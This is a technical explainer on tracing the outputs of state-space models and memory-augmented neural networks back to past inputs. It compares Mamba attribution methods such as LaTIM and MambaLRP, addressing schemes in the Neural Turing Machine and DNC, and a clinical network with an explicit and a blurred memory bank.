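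| Measure | Event 1 | Event 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution, coefficients fixed | 6.4 | 3.0 | 9.4 |
| Counterfactual effect of deletion | 6.4 | −0.6 | 5.8 |
| Shapley value | 8.2 | 1.2 | 9.4 |

Both figures for event 2 are right because they compare what happened with different alternatives. The contribution of 3.0 is how much lower the read would be if event 2 had written the value 0 under the same key. The layer would still have erased part of event 1's content, and the read would be 6.4. Deleting event 2 also undoes the erasure, which had reduced event 1's contribution by 3.6, so the net effect of event 2 is 3.0 − 3.6 = −0.6.

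The same split holds for any layer whose coefficients depend only on the current input. For an output after step $j$, the effect of removing input $j$ is

$$C_i \Big(\prod_{k=j+1}^{i} A_k\Big)\Big[B_j x_j + (A_j - A_j^0)\, h_{j-1}\Big]$$

where $A_j^0$ is the coefficient that the layer would have used without the input. The first term in the brackets gives the contribution, and the second gives what the input did to the memory it found. Attention maps of Mamba contain only the first.

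The value of $A_j^0$ depends on what replaces the removed event. If we delete hour 12 and run the network for 39 steps, $A_{12}^0$ is 1 and the earlier state passes through unchanged. If we feed in zeros instead, Mamba still computes a step size. With no bias term, the step size is about 0.69, and with $A = -1$ this halves the state. A blank hour can therefore make the layer forget earlier inputs.

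The formula covers a single recurrent layer. In a deeper network, the first layer's output at hour 13 depends on the input from hour 12, so that input can affect the second layer's coefficients at every later step.

### Covering the whole block and the whole network

Wolf, Zimerman and Ali (2024), in *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation*, bring the convolution, the activation and the gate inside the sum. The SiLU function multiplies a number by its own sigmoid, a value between 0 and 1, so one can treat the sigmoid as one more coefficient. For each channel, a Mamba layer then becomes a single matrix:

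$$y = Hx, \qquad H = W\, \tilde\alpha\, Z\, M$$

From right to left, $M$ applies the convolution, $Z$ multiplies by the sigmoids, $\tilde\alpha$ holds the weights from the recurrence and $W$ multiplies by the gate. Mamba-2, a later version, has a further matrix for normalisation. Wolf and colleagues derive similar matrices for other recurrent designs, such as Griffin and RWKV, and report that including the extra parts improves explanations for both images and text.

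With this matrix, hour 12's weight includes what the convolution passed on to hours 13 to 15. But every coefficient is still frozen, so in the gate-and-value example, A would be credited with the whole output and B with none of it, as under the all-to-signal rule for LSTMs.

*LATIM* (Pitorro and Treviso, 2025) treats the activation differently, splitting a token's representation into parts from the neighbouring tokens that the convolution mixed. Its standard method applies SiLU to each part separately, which introduces an error because SiLU of a sum isn't the sum of the SiLUs. For two parts of 1 each, SiLU of the total is 1.76, while the two separate SiLUs are 0.73 each and add up to only 1.46. In a model with 48 layers, the average error per layer rose from 0.21 in the first third to 0.57 in the last.

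They also offer an exact version, which removes this activation and retrains the model. This reduces the error to zero and barely changes translation quality, which is 83.3 on a standard score, compared with 83.4 for the original. Wolf and colleagues make the parts add up without retraining by freezing the sigmoid. For example, if the parts total 2, the sigmoid is 0.88, so each part is multiplied by 0.88. In both cases, the recurrence's own coefficients still depend on the inputs, and zero error means only that the parts add up to the output.

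LaTIM's other change is to keep each token's contribution as a vector with one entry per channel and measure the vector's length. Weights of opposite sign cancel in an average but not in the length. However, the length doesn't show whether a token raised or lowered anything.

Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024), in *MambaLRP*, adapt layer-wise relevance propagation to Mamba and so avoid averaging over channels and multiplying maps. They require conservation, meaning that the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer. Starting with gradient times input, they find three places where the total changes:

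- At a SiLU activation with an input of 2, gradient times input gives 2.18 although the output is only 1.76. The surplus comes from the slope of the sigmoid, so they treat the sigmoid as a constant.
- In the recurrence, the gradient also runs through the input-dependent coefficients. They treat these as constants too.
- At the output gate, signal and gate each receive the full value of their product, which doubles the total. They let only half of the product pass gradients, so each side gets half.

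For a single recurrent channel, this assigns each input exactly its term in the unrolled sum, $\alpha_{i,j}x_j$. A single backward pass then carries these signed terms through all channels and layers.

These rules are not the only ones that conserve total relevance. A method that assigned all of it to the first token would too. The rules also treat similar products differently. Inside the recurrence, they assign all the relevance to the signal and none to the coefficient, but at the output gate they split it equally between the two factors. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues say the equal split better preserves the direction of the gradient and did better in their tests than assigning all the relevance to the signal. On LSTMs, the equal split had been nearly useless for ranking words, so which rule works seems to depend heavily on the architecture.

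### Deletion tests

Ali and colleagues tested their maps on vision models, which cut an image into patches and read them as a sequence. They masked between 10% and 90% of the pixels and measured the area under the accuracy curve. If a map is good, masking the most relevant pixels first should lower accuracy quickly, and masking the least relevant first should have little effect. They tested raw weights averaged over layers, rollout, and a version that also weights each layer's map by gradients for the predicted class.

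| Map | Most relevant first (lower is better): Mamba, Transformer | Least relevant first (higher is better): Mamba, Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Raw weights | 17.3, 20.7 | 34.0, 40.8 |
| Rollout | 18.8, 20.6 | 41.9, 43.5 |
| With gradients | 16.6, 15.4 | 39.6, 48.1 |

Ali and colleagues warn against comparing scores across the rows to decide which model is easier to explain, since the test compares maps of the same model. Mamba has the lower score in five of the six pairs, which is good in one column and bad in the other, and they suggest that it may simply be more sensitive to blacked-out patches. For Mamba, the map with gradients is best in the first test and rollout is best in the second, so it's unclear from these results which map to use.

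Rezaei Jafari and colleagues combine both deletion orders into one score: the area under the curve for least-relevant-first deletion minus the area for most-relevant-first. A random ranking therefore scores about 0, and higher is better. The first two columns are for a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, and the third is for a vision model. Scores are comparable only within a column.

| Method | Film reviews | Medical biographies | Images |
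|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.007 | −0.037 | −0.001 |
| Gradient times input | −0.043 | −1.434 | −0.018 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.322 | 1.937 | 1.217 |
| Rollout | 0.452 | 2.241 | 2.427 |
| Rollout with gradients | 0.341 | 5.326 | 2.676 |
| Relevance propagation without the Mamba rules | 0.820 | 5.305 | 2.548 |
| MambaLRP | 1.157 | 7.083 | 4.715 |

MambaLRP scores highest in every comparison, and gradient times input does no better than chance. When the researchers removed one rule at a time, the rule for the recurrence mattered most. Without it, the score on images fell from 4.715 to 0.144. The score was 4.022 without the gate rule and 4.618 without the activation rule.

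This result is slightly odd because the rule works by ignoring a real route of influence. The likely reason is that a gradient describes a very small change, and the coefficients may respond quite differently when a token disappears, so a noisy estimate of that influence can be worse than none. But the result doesn't show that the influence is small. In the delta rule example, frozen coefficients give event 2 a score of 3.0, while a deletion test would give −0.6.

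MambaLRP is fast enough to use on long texts. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues gave a small Mamba model 127 texts of up to 8,192 tokens and traced each word it generated. Most of the relevant tokens were among the most recent few, but some were spread across the whole context. In one case the model gave 1972 as an album's release date, and MambaLRP traced this to earlier mentions of dates. They conclude that the model can use information from far back. Changing those dates and running the model again would test this more directly.

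### Tests against an expected answer

In a copying task, it is fairly clear which input should matter for each output. Pitorro and Treviso trained small models to repeat a string of 50 tokens, then checked whether each map linked a copied token to its original or to the original's immediate neighbours. For Mamba-2, average precision (1 is perfect) was 0.49 for the averaged weights of Ali and colleagues and 0.86 for LaTIM with vector lengths. For the first Mamba, these methods scored 0.36 and 0.41, and MambaLRP scored 0.22. On a second measure, MambaLRP scored 0.40, below the 0.5 that random ranking gives.

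So the method that clearly won the deletion tests looks worse than chance here. The comparison is probably unfair, because Pitorro and Treviso took their maps from the layer where the model had learned to copy, whereas MambaLRP combines all the layers. A model may also need the tokens it has just copied to work out where it is in the string, but the expected answer doesn't include those tokens.

The translation test compared each map with human judgements of which German word corresponds to which English one. Among methods that combine all layers, MambaLRP had an error rate of 0.50 on the smaller model, better than LaTIM's 0.68. Among maps from the best single layer, LaTIM had an error rate of 0.46 and the averaged weights 0.84. But choosing the best layer requires already knowing the correct answer, so a doctor with an unexplained alarm wouldn't know which layer to look at. Human alignments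 also describe how words correspond between the languages, which may not match the words the model used, because a model can translate a word correctly by relying on its context.

A comparison with human gaze is even further removed from what the model computes. In *Bridging Human and Model Attention*, Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues (2026) compared saliency maps with eye-tracking data. On chest X-rays viewed by a single radiologist, MambaLRP's maps for Mamba scored 0.82 against the gaze maps on a measure of overlap where 1 is perfect, but the correlation between them was −0.01. The researchers interpret this to mean that the maps show the right places to look but not how strongly to attend to each.

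The overlap may be high only because both maps are blurry, since two blurry maps overlap well whatever the model does. Suppose an image has four patches, the radiologist's gaze is spread over them as 0.3, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2, and the model's relevance as 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2. The overlap measure gives 0.99 and the correlation is 0, but neither map singles out a region. The classifier was also right on only 64% of the test images, with three classes to choose from, and the researchers set all negative relevance to zero because gaze can't be negative. They describe MambaLRP's gate rule as assigning all relevance to the signal, whereas Rezaei Jafari and colleagues propose an equal split, so the researchers may have tested a different variant.

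### When the exact weight is a poor guide

Jiang, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Token Reduction for Long-Video Hybrid VLMs*, needed to choose which visual tokens a hybrid model could safely drop when answering questions about long videos. They wanted to keep about a quarter of the tokens. Scoring each token by the size of its implicit attention weight from the question, the obvious choice, lowered average accuracy by up to 8.1 points. They then removed the product of the $A_k$ from the score and kept only $C_i B_j$, the match between what the token writes and what the question reads. With selection at every layer, this score gave an accuracy of 61.98%, practically the same as the 61.97% without any reduction.

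The full weight is still correct for its own layer. In some layers, the product of the $A_k$ is close to zero over long distances, so almost nothing from early frames reaches the question through those layers. But other layers may depend on the same frames, and a weight from one layer can't show that. For the doctor, a near-zero weight on hour 12 in one layer is therefore weak evidence that hour 12 didn't matter.

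Dropped tokens can also leave information in the tokens that are kept. Jiang and colleagues ran the model once with all tokens and once with only the most important ones, then measured the angle between each retained token's internal representations in the two runs. In one setting, the angle about 40% of the way through the network was 45° in the hybrid and 22° in a Transformer. The retained tokens had apparently absorbed more from the others in the hybrid, although the two models differ in more than their layers. Attributing an answer to the retained tokens alone would miss the information they had absorbed from the dropped ones.

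### What normalised weights hide in a glucose forecaster

Isaac, Collin and Patel (2025), in *SSM-CGM*, use implicit attention to explain forecasts of blood glucose. Their Mamba-based model reads up to 48 hours of measurements from a glucose sensor and a fitness tracker, taken every five minutes, and predicts the next hour. They trained it on data from 741 people. To show when past readings mattered, they unroll the recurrence into weights $K_{\ell j}$ from step $j$ to step $\ell$, add up the absolute values over the channels, and divide by the total:

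$$\alpha_{\ell j} = \frac{\lVert K_{\ell j} \rVert_1}{\sum_{m \le \ell} \lVert K_{\ell m} \rVert_1}$$

A softmax of logarithms, with a tiny added constant, effectively divides each value by the total. The resulting weights are positive and add up to 1, like a Transformer's attention weights. On average, recent readings had the most weight, but individuals had distinct peaks at particular times in the past.

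The normalisation removes the sign and overall scale of the weights. With a single channel, weights of 0.03 and 0.01 on two readings become 0.75 and 0.25, and so do weights of −3 and 1. With the first pair, a higher value at the earlier reading raises the layer's output slightly. With the second, it lowers the output a hundred times as strongly. A patient who saw 0.75 next to a meal couldn't tell which case applied.

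The map also omits the readings. If the layer's input at the earlier step was 0, that step contributed nothing, but its weight is still 0.75. Isaac and colleagues also leave out the direct connection from the current input to the output, because otherwise the latest reading would dominate the map. This makes the rest of the map easier to see, but the map then doesn't show how much the layer relies on the latest reading.

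Isaac and colleagues call the maps associational, and for "what if" questions they change an input and run the model again. Raising the planned heart rate for the next hour by two standard deviations changed the average forecast by up to −5.0 mg/dL. This number has a sign and a unit. It also includes the influence that the weights leave out, because the model recomputes its coefficients on the second run. The same could be done for past readings, with one extra run for each.

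## When an explicit memory makes events traceable

In a recurrent layer, an analyst has to work out the weights on past inputs from a blended state. An explicit memory may make this easier, depending on how the network fills the memory's slots and what else it carries forward. If the address of each slot identifies an event, the doctor could answer her question from a log of the slots that the network read at hour 40.

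### Four conditions

A log of reads identifies the events behind an output if four conditions hold:

1. Each event has its own slot, and no other event writes to it.
2. What the network writes to that slot depends on that event only.
3. Each read draws on few slots.
4. No past event reaches the output by another route.

These conditions come from analyzing how a log can go wrong, not from experiments. A small example shows what happens when each one fails alone. Suppose the values at hours 12, 13 and 14 are 4, 10 and 1. At hour 40, the network reads the slot for hour 13 and outputs its content.

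| What goes wrong | Output | Slots in the log | Effect of removing hour 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | Hour 13's | None |
| Hours 12 and 13 add their values to the same slot | 14 | One slot that two hours share | Lowers the output by 4 |
| The network writes the running total at every hour | 14 | Hour 13's | Lowers the output by 4 |
| The read weights all three slots equally | 5 | All three | Lowers the output by 1.3 |
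| The network also adds hour 12's value to the output directly | 14 | Hour 13's | Lowers the output by 4 |

The running total and the direct route seem the most dangerous failures, because the log looks normal. The equal weights do the least harm. The log is correct, and each weight times its slot's content gives that slot's exact share of the output, but with forty slots the doctor would get a list of forty hours.

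The fourth condition is hard to meet because almost any useful memory chooses slots according to what the network has seen. Suppose the network reads hour 13's slot only because hour 14 brought a value above zero, and would otherwise have read hour 12's. Without hour 14 the output would be 4 instead of 10, yet hour 14 isn't in the log. Hour 14 affects the output through the choice of slot, which acts much like the gate in the gate-and-value example. A log can therefore usually show which events supplied the content, but not why the network read those slots.

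### Networks that learn where to write

The controller of a Neural Turing Machine learns where to write, and its design doesn't force it to keep events apart. To search by content, it scores each slot by its cosine similarity to a key, multiplies the scores by a factor $\beta$ that sharpens the focus as it grows, and turns them into weights with a softmax, as attention does. The controller can then blend these weights with those from the previous step and shift the result to neighbouring slots, which can blur the focus. In an example from Graves and colleagues, shift weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 spread a focus on one slot over three. A second such shift would leave only 0.66 in the middle. To counter this, the controller raises every weight to a power $\gamma$ and rescales. With $\gamma = 2$, the weights 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 become about 0.015, 0.97 and 0.015, so a little of each event still ends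 up in the neighbouring slots.

Trained networks use this freedom differently for different tasks. When the task was to copy a sequence, the network gave each event its own slot, although nothing required it to. It wrote each vector to a single slot, moved on by one slot for the next vector, and later read the slots in the same order.

In a recall task, each item consisted of three consecutive vectors. At the end of each item, the controller wrote a compressed version of the three vectors to one slot, which it later used to find the item. The content of that slot depends on three events.

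In a third task, the network predicted the next bit in sequences of 200 bits, where each bit's probability depended on the previous five bits. It returned to the same slot whenever the same five bits came up, apparently to count the ones and zeros that followed them. There are 32 possible runs of five bits, so with one slot for each, a slot would combine about six observations on average. Someone using a log of reads could therefore trace a prediction to a tally, but not to a single event.

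One can't tell from the architecture alone whether a Neural Turing Machine is traceable. Some older slot-based memories blend events by design. *Taxonomy for Memory in RNNs* describes Kanerva's sparse distributed memory of 1988, which adds each item to the counters of every slot whose address lies within a set distance, so no slot is reserved for a single item.

Traceability also depends on the type of controller. A feedforward controller, unlike a recurrent one, has no internal state that could carry information about events outside the memory slots, and Graves and colleagues note that its reads and writes are usually easier to interpret. But it can imitate a recurrent network by reading and writing the same slot at every step, which effectively makes that slot a recurrent state.

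The differentiable neural computer (DNC), which Graves, Wayne and colleagues (2016), in *Hybrid computing using a neural network with dynamic external memory*, introduced as a successor to the Neural Turing Machine, keeps track of which slots are free. Each slot has a usage $u$ between 0 and 1, which rises when the network writes there and can fall after a read if the controller releases the slot. The network sorts the slots from least to most used and allocates to the $j$-th slot in that order

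$$a_{(j)} = (1 - u_{(j)}) \prod_{i<j} u_{(i)}$$

With usages of 0.1, 0.5 and 1, the allocations are 0.9, 0.05 and 0. If some slot is completely unused, a single slot gets the whole allocation. The write weights are

$$w = g^w\,[\,g^a a + (1-g^a)\,c\,]$$

where $c$ comes from a search by content, and the controller sets the gates $g^w$ and $g^a$. With both gates at 1 and a slot free, an event gets a slot to itself. With $g^a$ at 0, the controller edits a slot that it already used.

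The DNC also records the order of its writes in a matrix $L$. The entry $L[i,j]$ is close to 1 if the network wrote to slot $i$ right after slot $j$, so multiplying the read weights by $L$ shifts them to the slot written next. These links help the network replay a sequence, but they also let the order of earlier events determine which slot it reads.

Given a map of the London Underground, a DNC wrote each connection between two stations to a separate slot, and a simple classifier could recover the connection from the slot's content. In a block puzzle, the network read several goals, each a list of constraints such as "block 6 below 2", and later had to carry out one of them. Just after the network had written a goal to memory, a classifier could use the memory to predict the first move the network would make many steps later. The classifier was right 89% of the time, compared with 17% for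 a guess based on how common each move was. The best first move depends on the board as well as on the constraints, so here the slots held the result of a computation over several inputs. Graves and colleagues describe this as planning. Someone tracing an output therefore can't assume that a slot records the step at which it was written.

The equations of the DNC allow for this, because the controller is an LSTM that also receives what the network read at the previous step. Anything it writes can therefore depend on the whole history. The output has two parts:

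$$y_t = \upsilon_t + W_r\,[r_t^1; \dots; r_t^R]$$

The vectors $r_t^1$ to $r_t^R$ are the current reads, and $\upsilon_t$ comes directly from the controller. An analyst with access to the model can compute both parts of the output. If most of the alarm score came from $\upsilon_t$, the reads logged at hour 40 would account for little of it.

### One slot for every input

*End-To-End Memory Networks* (Sukhbaatar, Szlam and colleagues, 2015) describes a model that answers questions about short stories. The model stores each of the latest 50 sentences in its own slot rather than learning where to write. For each sentence $i$, it computes a vector $m_i$ for matching and a vector $c_i$ for content, each from the sentence's words and position. It turns the question into a vector $u$ and reads as an attention layer does, with $u$ as the query, the $m_i$ as keys and the $c_i$ as values. It adds the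 result to the query and uses the sum as the query for the next read, or hop. After the last hop, it computes the answer from the final sum.

Each sentence has its own slot, and other sentences affect that slot's content only slightly, by changing the sentence's position. The network counts positions backwards from the question, so deleting a sentence changes the position of every sentence before it. The story affects the answer only through the contents of the slots and through which slots the network reads.

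The reads are soft, but training can concentrate their weight on a few sentences. Sukhbaatar and colleagues used bAbI, a collection of generated stories with labels marking the sentences that each answer requires. The network didn't see these labels during training. When asked where John was, it put 0.60 of the weight in its first read on "John travelled to the bathroom" and 0.37 on the earlier "John went to the bedroom". In its second read, it put 0.98 on the bathroom sentence.

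In another story, the question was "Where is the milk?". The first two hops focused on the sentence in which John takes the milk, with weights of 0.88 and 1.00, and the third focused on the sentence in which he moves to the hallway. The network probably selected the hallway sentence because the earlier hops had retrieved the one linking John to the milk. Several hops can thus show part of the reason for choosing a slot that a single read would not show. These stories are illustrations, so they don't show how often the weights fall on the right sentences.

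A Transformer's key-value cache also has one slot per token, and the model never overwrites a slot. In the first layer, the key and value depend only on the token and its position. But that layer's output for each token includes a weighted average of values from earlier tokens, and the second layer computes its keys and values from this output.

Suppose the inputs at hours 12 and 13 are 4 and 10. At hour 13, the first layer weights both equally and adds their average to hour 13's own value, giving 10 + 7 = 17. If the second layer stores the 17 and hour 40 reads only that slot, the log lists only hour 13, although 2 of the 17 came from hour 12. In a two-layer model, hour 12 can affect the output at hour 40 through the second-layer record of any of the 29 hours from 12 to 40. Each further layer multiplies the number of routes. Above the first layer, a slot's position therefore shows which token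 the model was processing when it made the record, but not which tokens the record draws on.

### Reading one slot at a time

Hard addressing deals with the problem of long logs. In *Dynamic Neural Turing Machine with Continuous and Discrete Addressing Schemes*, Gulcehre, Chandar and colleagues (2016) gave each slot changeable content and a learned address that stays fixed after training. The controller computes weights over the slots much as in the Neural Turing Machine. For both reads and writes, the discrete version uses these weights as probabilities to sample a single slot during training, and takes the slot with the largest weight afterwards.

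Each access then involves exactly one slot, but two events can write to the same slot at different times. To make this less likely, the network lowers the weights of slots it used recently, by an amount the controller sets. The written content depends on the controller's state as well as the current input, so with a recurrent controller it may include information about earlier events.

Gulcehre and colleagues also found that a network with a recurrent controller can learn to ignore the memory and work as an ordinary recurrent network. They discouraged this by penalizing the network for reading slots it hadn't written to and by training the controller to predict the next input. In a caption, they remark that the discrete model usually reads empty slots. A log of such reads would be very little help in tracing the output to past inputs.

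Sparse reads are a compromise in which the network averages a few slots and ignores the rest. *Scaling Memory-Augmented Neural Networks with Sparse Reads and Writes* (2016) compares content addressing to kernel smoothing, a statistical method that estimates a value by averaging nearby observations. On that view, a read may need only a few close matches.

| Design | Own slot for each event | Content from that event only | Few slots per read | No other route, apart from the choice of slots |
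|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Turing Machine | If the network learns it | If the network learns it | If the network learns it | With a feedforward controller |
| DNC | Likely while slots are free | No guarantee | If the network learns it | No |
| End-to-end memory network | Yes | Yes, apart from position | If the network learns it | Yes |
| Discrete addressing | Likely while slots are free | No guarantee | Yes | With a feedforward controller |
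| Key-value cache | Yes | In the first layer | If the network learns it | If the log covers every layer |

### Training a choice that has no gradient

A hard read is difficult to train. If the scores of three slots are 1.0, 1.9 and 1.4, the network reads the second slot, and it still does if the first score rises to 1.1. A small change in the scores doesn't change the output, so the gradient is zero and can't be used to determine which score to raise.

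REINFORCE, a method from reinforcement learning, gets around this by drawing the slot at random and strengthening choices that turn out well. Let $z_i$ be the score of slot $i$, $p_i$ its probability under a softmax, and $R$ the reward, for example the log-probability that the network gave to the correct answer. If the network drew slot $j$, the estimated gradient for $z_i$ is

$$\hat g_i = (R - b)\,(1_{i=j} - p_i)$$

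where $1_{i=j}$ is 1 if slot $i$ is the one it drew and 0 otherwise, and $b$ is a baseline. With any fixed $b$, the estimate is correct on average.

Suppose the probabilities are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and the first slot holds the relevant record. Reading that slot gives a reward of 12, and reading either of the others gives 10. The average reward is 10.4, so the true gradient for the first slot's score is 0.2 × (12 − 10.4) = 0.32. Without a baseline, the estimate is 12 × 0.8 = 9.6 when the network draws the first slot and 10 × (−0.2) = −2 when it draws another. The estimates average to 0.32, but each one is far off, and four out of five on average have the wrong sign. Their standard deviation is 4.64, so reducing the standard error to a tenth of the gradient would take about 21,000 draws.

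Most of this noise comes from the reward of 10 that the network receives regardless of what it reads. With a baseline of 10.4, the two estimates become 1.28 and 0.08, the standard deviation falls to 0.48, and 225 draws are enough. A real network has another source of noise. A model that makes one read and one write in each of 40 hours makes 80 choices but receives only one reward, at the end, so the estimate for each choice also varies with the other 79.

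Gulcehre and colleagues subtracted a running average from the reward, divided the result by the reward's standard deviation, and trained a second network to predict the reward from the input. The model read handwritten digits pixel by pixel in a shuffled order. Its accuracy was 89.6% with the running average as the baseline and 92.3% with the second network's prediction.

The Gumbel-Softmax method takes a different approach. It draws a random number $g_i$ for each slot from the Gumbel distribution and picks the slot with the largest $\log p_i + g_i$. This selects each slot with exactly its probability $p_i$. It also computes a soft version of the same draw, with a temperature $\tau$:

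$$y_i = \frac{\exp\big((\log p_i + g_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big((\log p_j + g_j)/\tau\big)}$$

In the straight-through variant, the network uses the hard choice to compute its output and the gradient of the soft version to train.

With the same probabilities and random numbers of 1.2, −0.1 and 0.3, the totals are −0.41, −0.79 and −0.90, so the network reads the first slot. If the slots hold 4, 10 and 1, the read returns 4. At a temperature of 0.5, the soft weights are 0.545, 0.253 and 0.202, and a soft read would return 4.9. The gradient of the soft read with respect to the second slot's score is about 2.6, because a higher score would pull the average towards 10. This gradient gives the network information about a slot it didn't read, which a single REINFORCE draw can't provide.

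However, this is the gradient of the soft read, which the network didn't use. The gradient of the average hard read is 0.5 × (10 − 6.1) = 1.95, and the straight-through estimates need not average to that even over many draws. A lower temperature reduces the mismatch (at 0.1, the first slot's soft weight is 0.97), but then most draws give a gradient close to zero and a few give a very large one, so the variance rises again.

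Gulcehre and colleagues found hard addressing difficult to train on bAbI. With a feedforward controller, the average error was 12.8% with soft addressing and 68.3% with hard addressing. Starting with soft addressing and gradually switching to hard during training lowered the error from 68.3% to 37.8%. Switching only after training gave 57.2%, so one can't simply train a soft memory and then make its addressing hard to get a readable log.

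With a GRU as the controller and three accesses per step, hard addressing had a slightly lower error than soft addressing (21.8% versus 24.2%). Gulcehre and colleagues suggest that this is because some questions need the precise retrieval of one fact. Another possible reason is that the GRU can use its own state when the memory is hard to use. The memory must still help, since an LSTM without one had an error of 36.4%. But because the GRU's state can also carry information, hard addressing worked best in the network whose log is least likely to be complete.

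### Explaining answers by their reads

*Understanding Memory Modules on Learning Simple Algorithms* (2019) analyses the general strategies that memory networks learn for reversing sequences and evaluating arithmetic expressions. In *A Discussion about Explainable Inference on Sequential Data via Memory-Tracking* (2021), La Rosa, Capobianco and Nardi instead use a network's reads from memory to explain single answers.

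They simplified the DNC to make its reads easier to trace. Their network writes only by allocation, so it avoids overwriting slots while there is room. It has no temporal links, and it doesn't feed its reads back into the controller. But the controller is still an LSTM, so what it writes at one step can include information from earlier steps. It also still has a direct connection to the output.

A separate module keeps the log. At each step, it links the current input to every slot whose write weight is above the mean and records the slots with the largest read weights. It then ranks the inputs by how often the network read their slots. This takes almost no extra computation.

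La Rosa and colleagues tested the ranking on the Story Cloze Test, where a model reads four sentences and chooses between two endings. They ranked the four sentences by how often the network read their words while processing the ending it chose. They then gave the network only one of the sentences and checked how often it chose the same ending as before.

| Sentence given | Training set | Development set | Test set |
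|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked highest | 66.0% | 73.3% | 63.8% |
| Random | 57.5% | 60.0% | 55.6% |
| Ranked lowest | 51.3% | 53.3% | 53.6% |

The order is right on all three sets, so the reads contain some information about which sentences matter. La Rosa and colleagues also claim that the top sentences are sufficient for the network to reproduce its choice. That seems too strong, since a coin toss would match the original choice half the time, and on the test set the top sentence fails to reproduce it in more than a third of cases. A run with no sentences would also have been useful, because the endings alone may determine some choices.

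In one of their examples, a story about two people who meet through an online game, the four sentences had 4%, 21%, 36% and 39% of the reads, and the network gave the happy ending a probability of 89%. Reversing the meaning of the fourth sentence lowered this to 61%, reversing the third lowered it to 78%, and reversing both lowered it to 37% and changed the answer. But replacing the second sentence, which had 21% of the reads, did not change the probability.

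The ranking also depends on which memory slots the module counts at each step, a setting separate from the network. On the development set, when the module counted only the most-read slot, the top sentence reproduced 75.6% of choices and the bottom one 60.0%. When it counted every slot above the median, the top sentence reproduced 40.0% and the bottom one 48.9%, so the ranking was reversed. La Rosa and colleagues acknowledge that they have no general rule for choosing this setting.

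The other experiment has a known answer. An agent walks down a corridor with a symbol at each step, and at the end it must turn north or south. Only one symbol shows the right way, and the starting position indicates which one. As the agents learned to solve the maze, the step with the relevant symbol increasingly appeared among the two most-read slots. This is better evidence than the stories, although in a short corridor two random picks would often include the right step. In the five-step maze that La Rosa (2024) uses as an illustration in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods*, they would include it 40% of the time.

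The starting position matters as much as the symbol because it determines which symbol the agent should use. La Rosa and colleagues counted two slots instead of one partly because the agent might read the first step equally often. If the LSTM carried the starting position in its own state, that step might not appear among the reads. La Rosa and colleagues also warn that the network could ignore its memory for some predictions, and that this is hard to detect. During training they randomly cut the connection between controller and output to make the network rely more on memory, but they consider the problem unsolved.

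### Summaries in plain language

When a session becomes too long for a language model to keep in full, the model can write a summary and continue from that. The summary is an unusual explicit memory because its records are sentences that anyone can read. If the model keeps nothing else, the earlier session can affect later outputs only through the summary. The doctor could delete a line from it, run the model again and see whether the alarm still goes off.

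She would still have to trace the line back to the hours it summarises. A line such as "pressure unstable overnight, improved with fluids" might combine twelve blood pressure readings and two notes about treatment. If the model later summarises the summary, the line may become "unstable first night", which is even harder to trace to any particular hour.

How hard a line is to trace depends on the kind of statement it makes. "Lowest pressure 52" traces to a single reading if only one hour had that value. "Average pressure 70 from hour 9 to hour 20" weights each of the twelve hours equally. She can check both statements against the file.

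The model could also cite the relevant hours after each line. But it generates these citations the same way it generates the rest of the text, so they may be incomplete or wrong. To test them, she could delete the cited hours, have the model write the summary again and see whether the line changes. If the model picks its words at random, she would need to repeat this several times, because the wording may change even when the input doesn't.

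A line such as "no fever overnight" is even harder to trace because it depends on every temperature reading from that night, any one of which could have made it false. But removing any single normal reading would leave the line unchanged, so a test that removes one hour at a time would show no effect for any hour.

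## A clinical network with an explicit and a blurred memory

Chakraborty and colleagues propose a network that keeps a few hours in an explicit bank, one per slot, and blends the rest into a second bank, which they call blurred. The division follows the 1968 Atkinson–Shiffrin model of human memory, which separates a small short-term store from a long-term one. The doctor could look up which slots the network read at hour 40, but whether that answers her question depends on what the slots contain.

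### How an hour enters and leaves the explicit bank

The controller is a two-layer GRU. Each hour it receives the new measurements $x_t$, its own previous state, and what the network read from memory an hour earlier. From these it computes a search key for each bank, a record $m_t$ to store, and an erase vector for the blurred bank.

The network reads before it writes. It compares each key with the slots of the corresponding bank by cosine similarity. From the explicit bank it takes a single slot, a hard choice that it learns with the Gumbel-Softmax method. From the blurred bank it takes a weighted average of all slots. A gate $g_t$, which is one number between 0 and 1, then mixes the two results, $r^E_t$ and $r^B_t$:

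$$g_t = \sigma\big(a_B \cdot r^B_t + a_E \cdot r^E_t + b_g\big), \qquad r_t = \mathrm{ReLU}\big((1-g_t)\, W_B\, r^B_t + g_t\, W_E\, r^E_t + b_r\big)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and a last layer turns $r_t$ into the prediction. The network can repeat the read several times within the same hour.

It then stores $m_t$ in the explicit bank. Once the bank is full, an old record has to go, and the network computes an eviction score for each slot $i$:

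$$s_i = 1 - (d_i + \gamma_t u_i), \qquad d_i = \frac{\exp\big(1-\cos(m_t, E_i)\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big(1-\cos(m_t, E_j)\big)}$$

$E_i$ is the slot's content, so $d_i$ is large for records that differ from the new one. The usage $u_i$ is a running average of how often the network reads the slot. Each hour it falls to 0.7 of its previous value, then gains 0.3 if the network has just read the slot. The controller sets $\gamma_t$, a number between 0 and 1 that determines how much usage counts.

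Suppose the bank has three slots holding the records from hours 12, 31 and 39. At hour 40 the network reads hour 12's slot, and $\gamma_t$ is 0.5.

| Slot | Similarity to the new record | Usage before and after the read | Eviction score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hour 12 | 0.1 | 0.20, 0.44 | 0.34 |
| Hour 31 | 0.3 | 0.50, 0.35 | 0.46 |
| Hour 39 | 0.9 | 0, 0 | 0.80 |

Hour 39 has the highest score because it resembles the new record and the network hasn't read it, so hour 40 takes its slot. While a patient is stable, each new hour will tend to replace a similar one, and the unusual hours will stay. That seems a sensible way to use a few slots, although an hour with a loose sensor is also unusual and would probably stay too.

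The evicted record $\hat m_t$ moves to the blurred bank, but not alone. The network first mixes it with the new record:

$$m^B_t = \mathrm{ReLU}\big((1-f_t)\, W_1 m_t + f_t\, W_2 \hat m_t + b_m\big)$$

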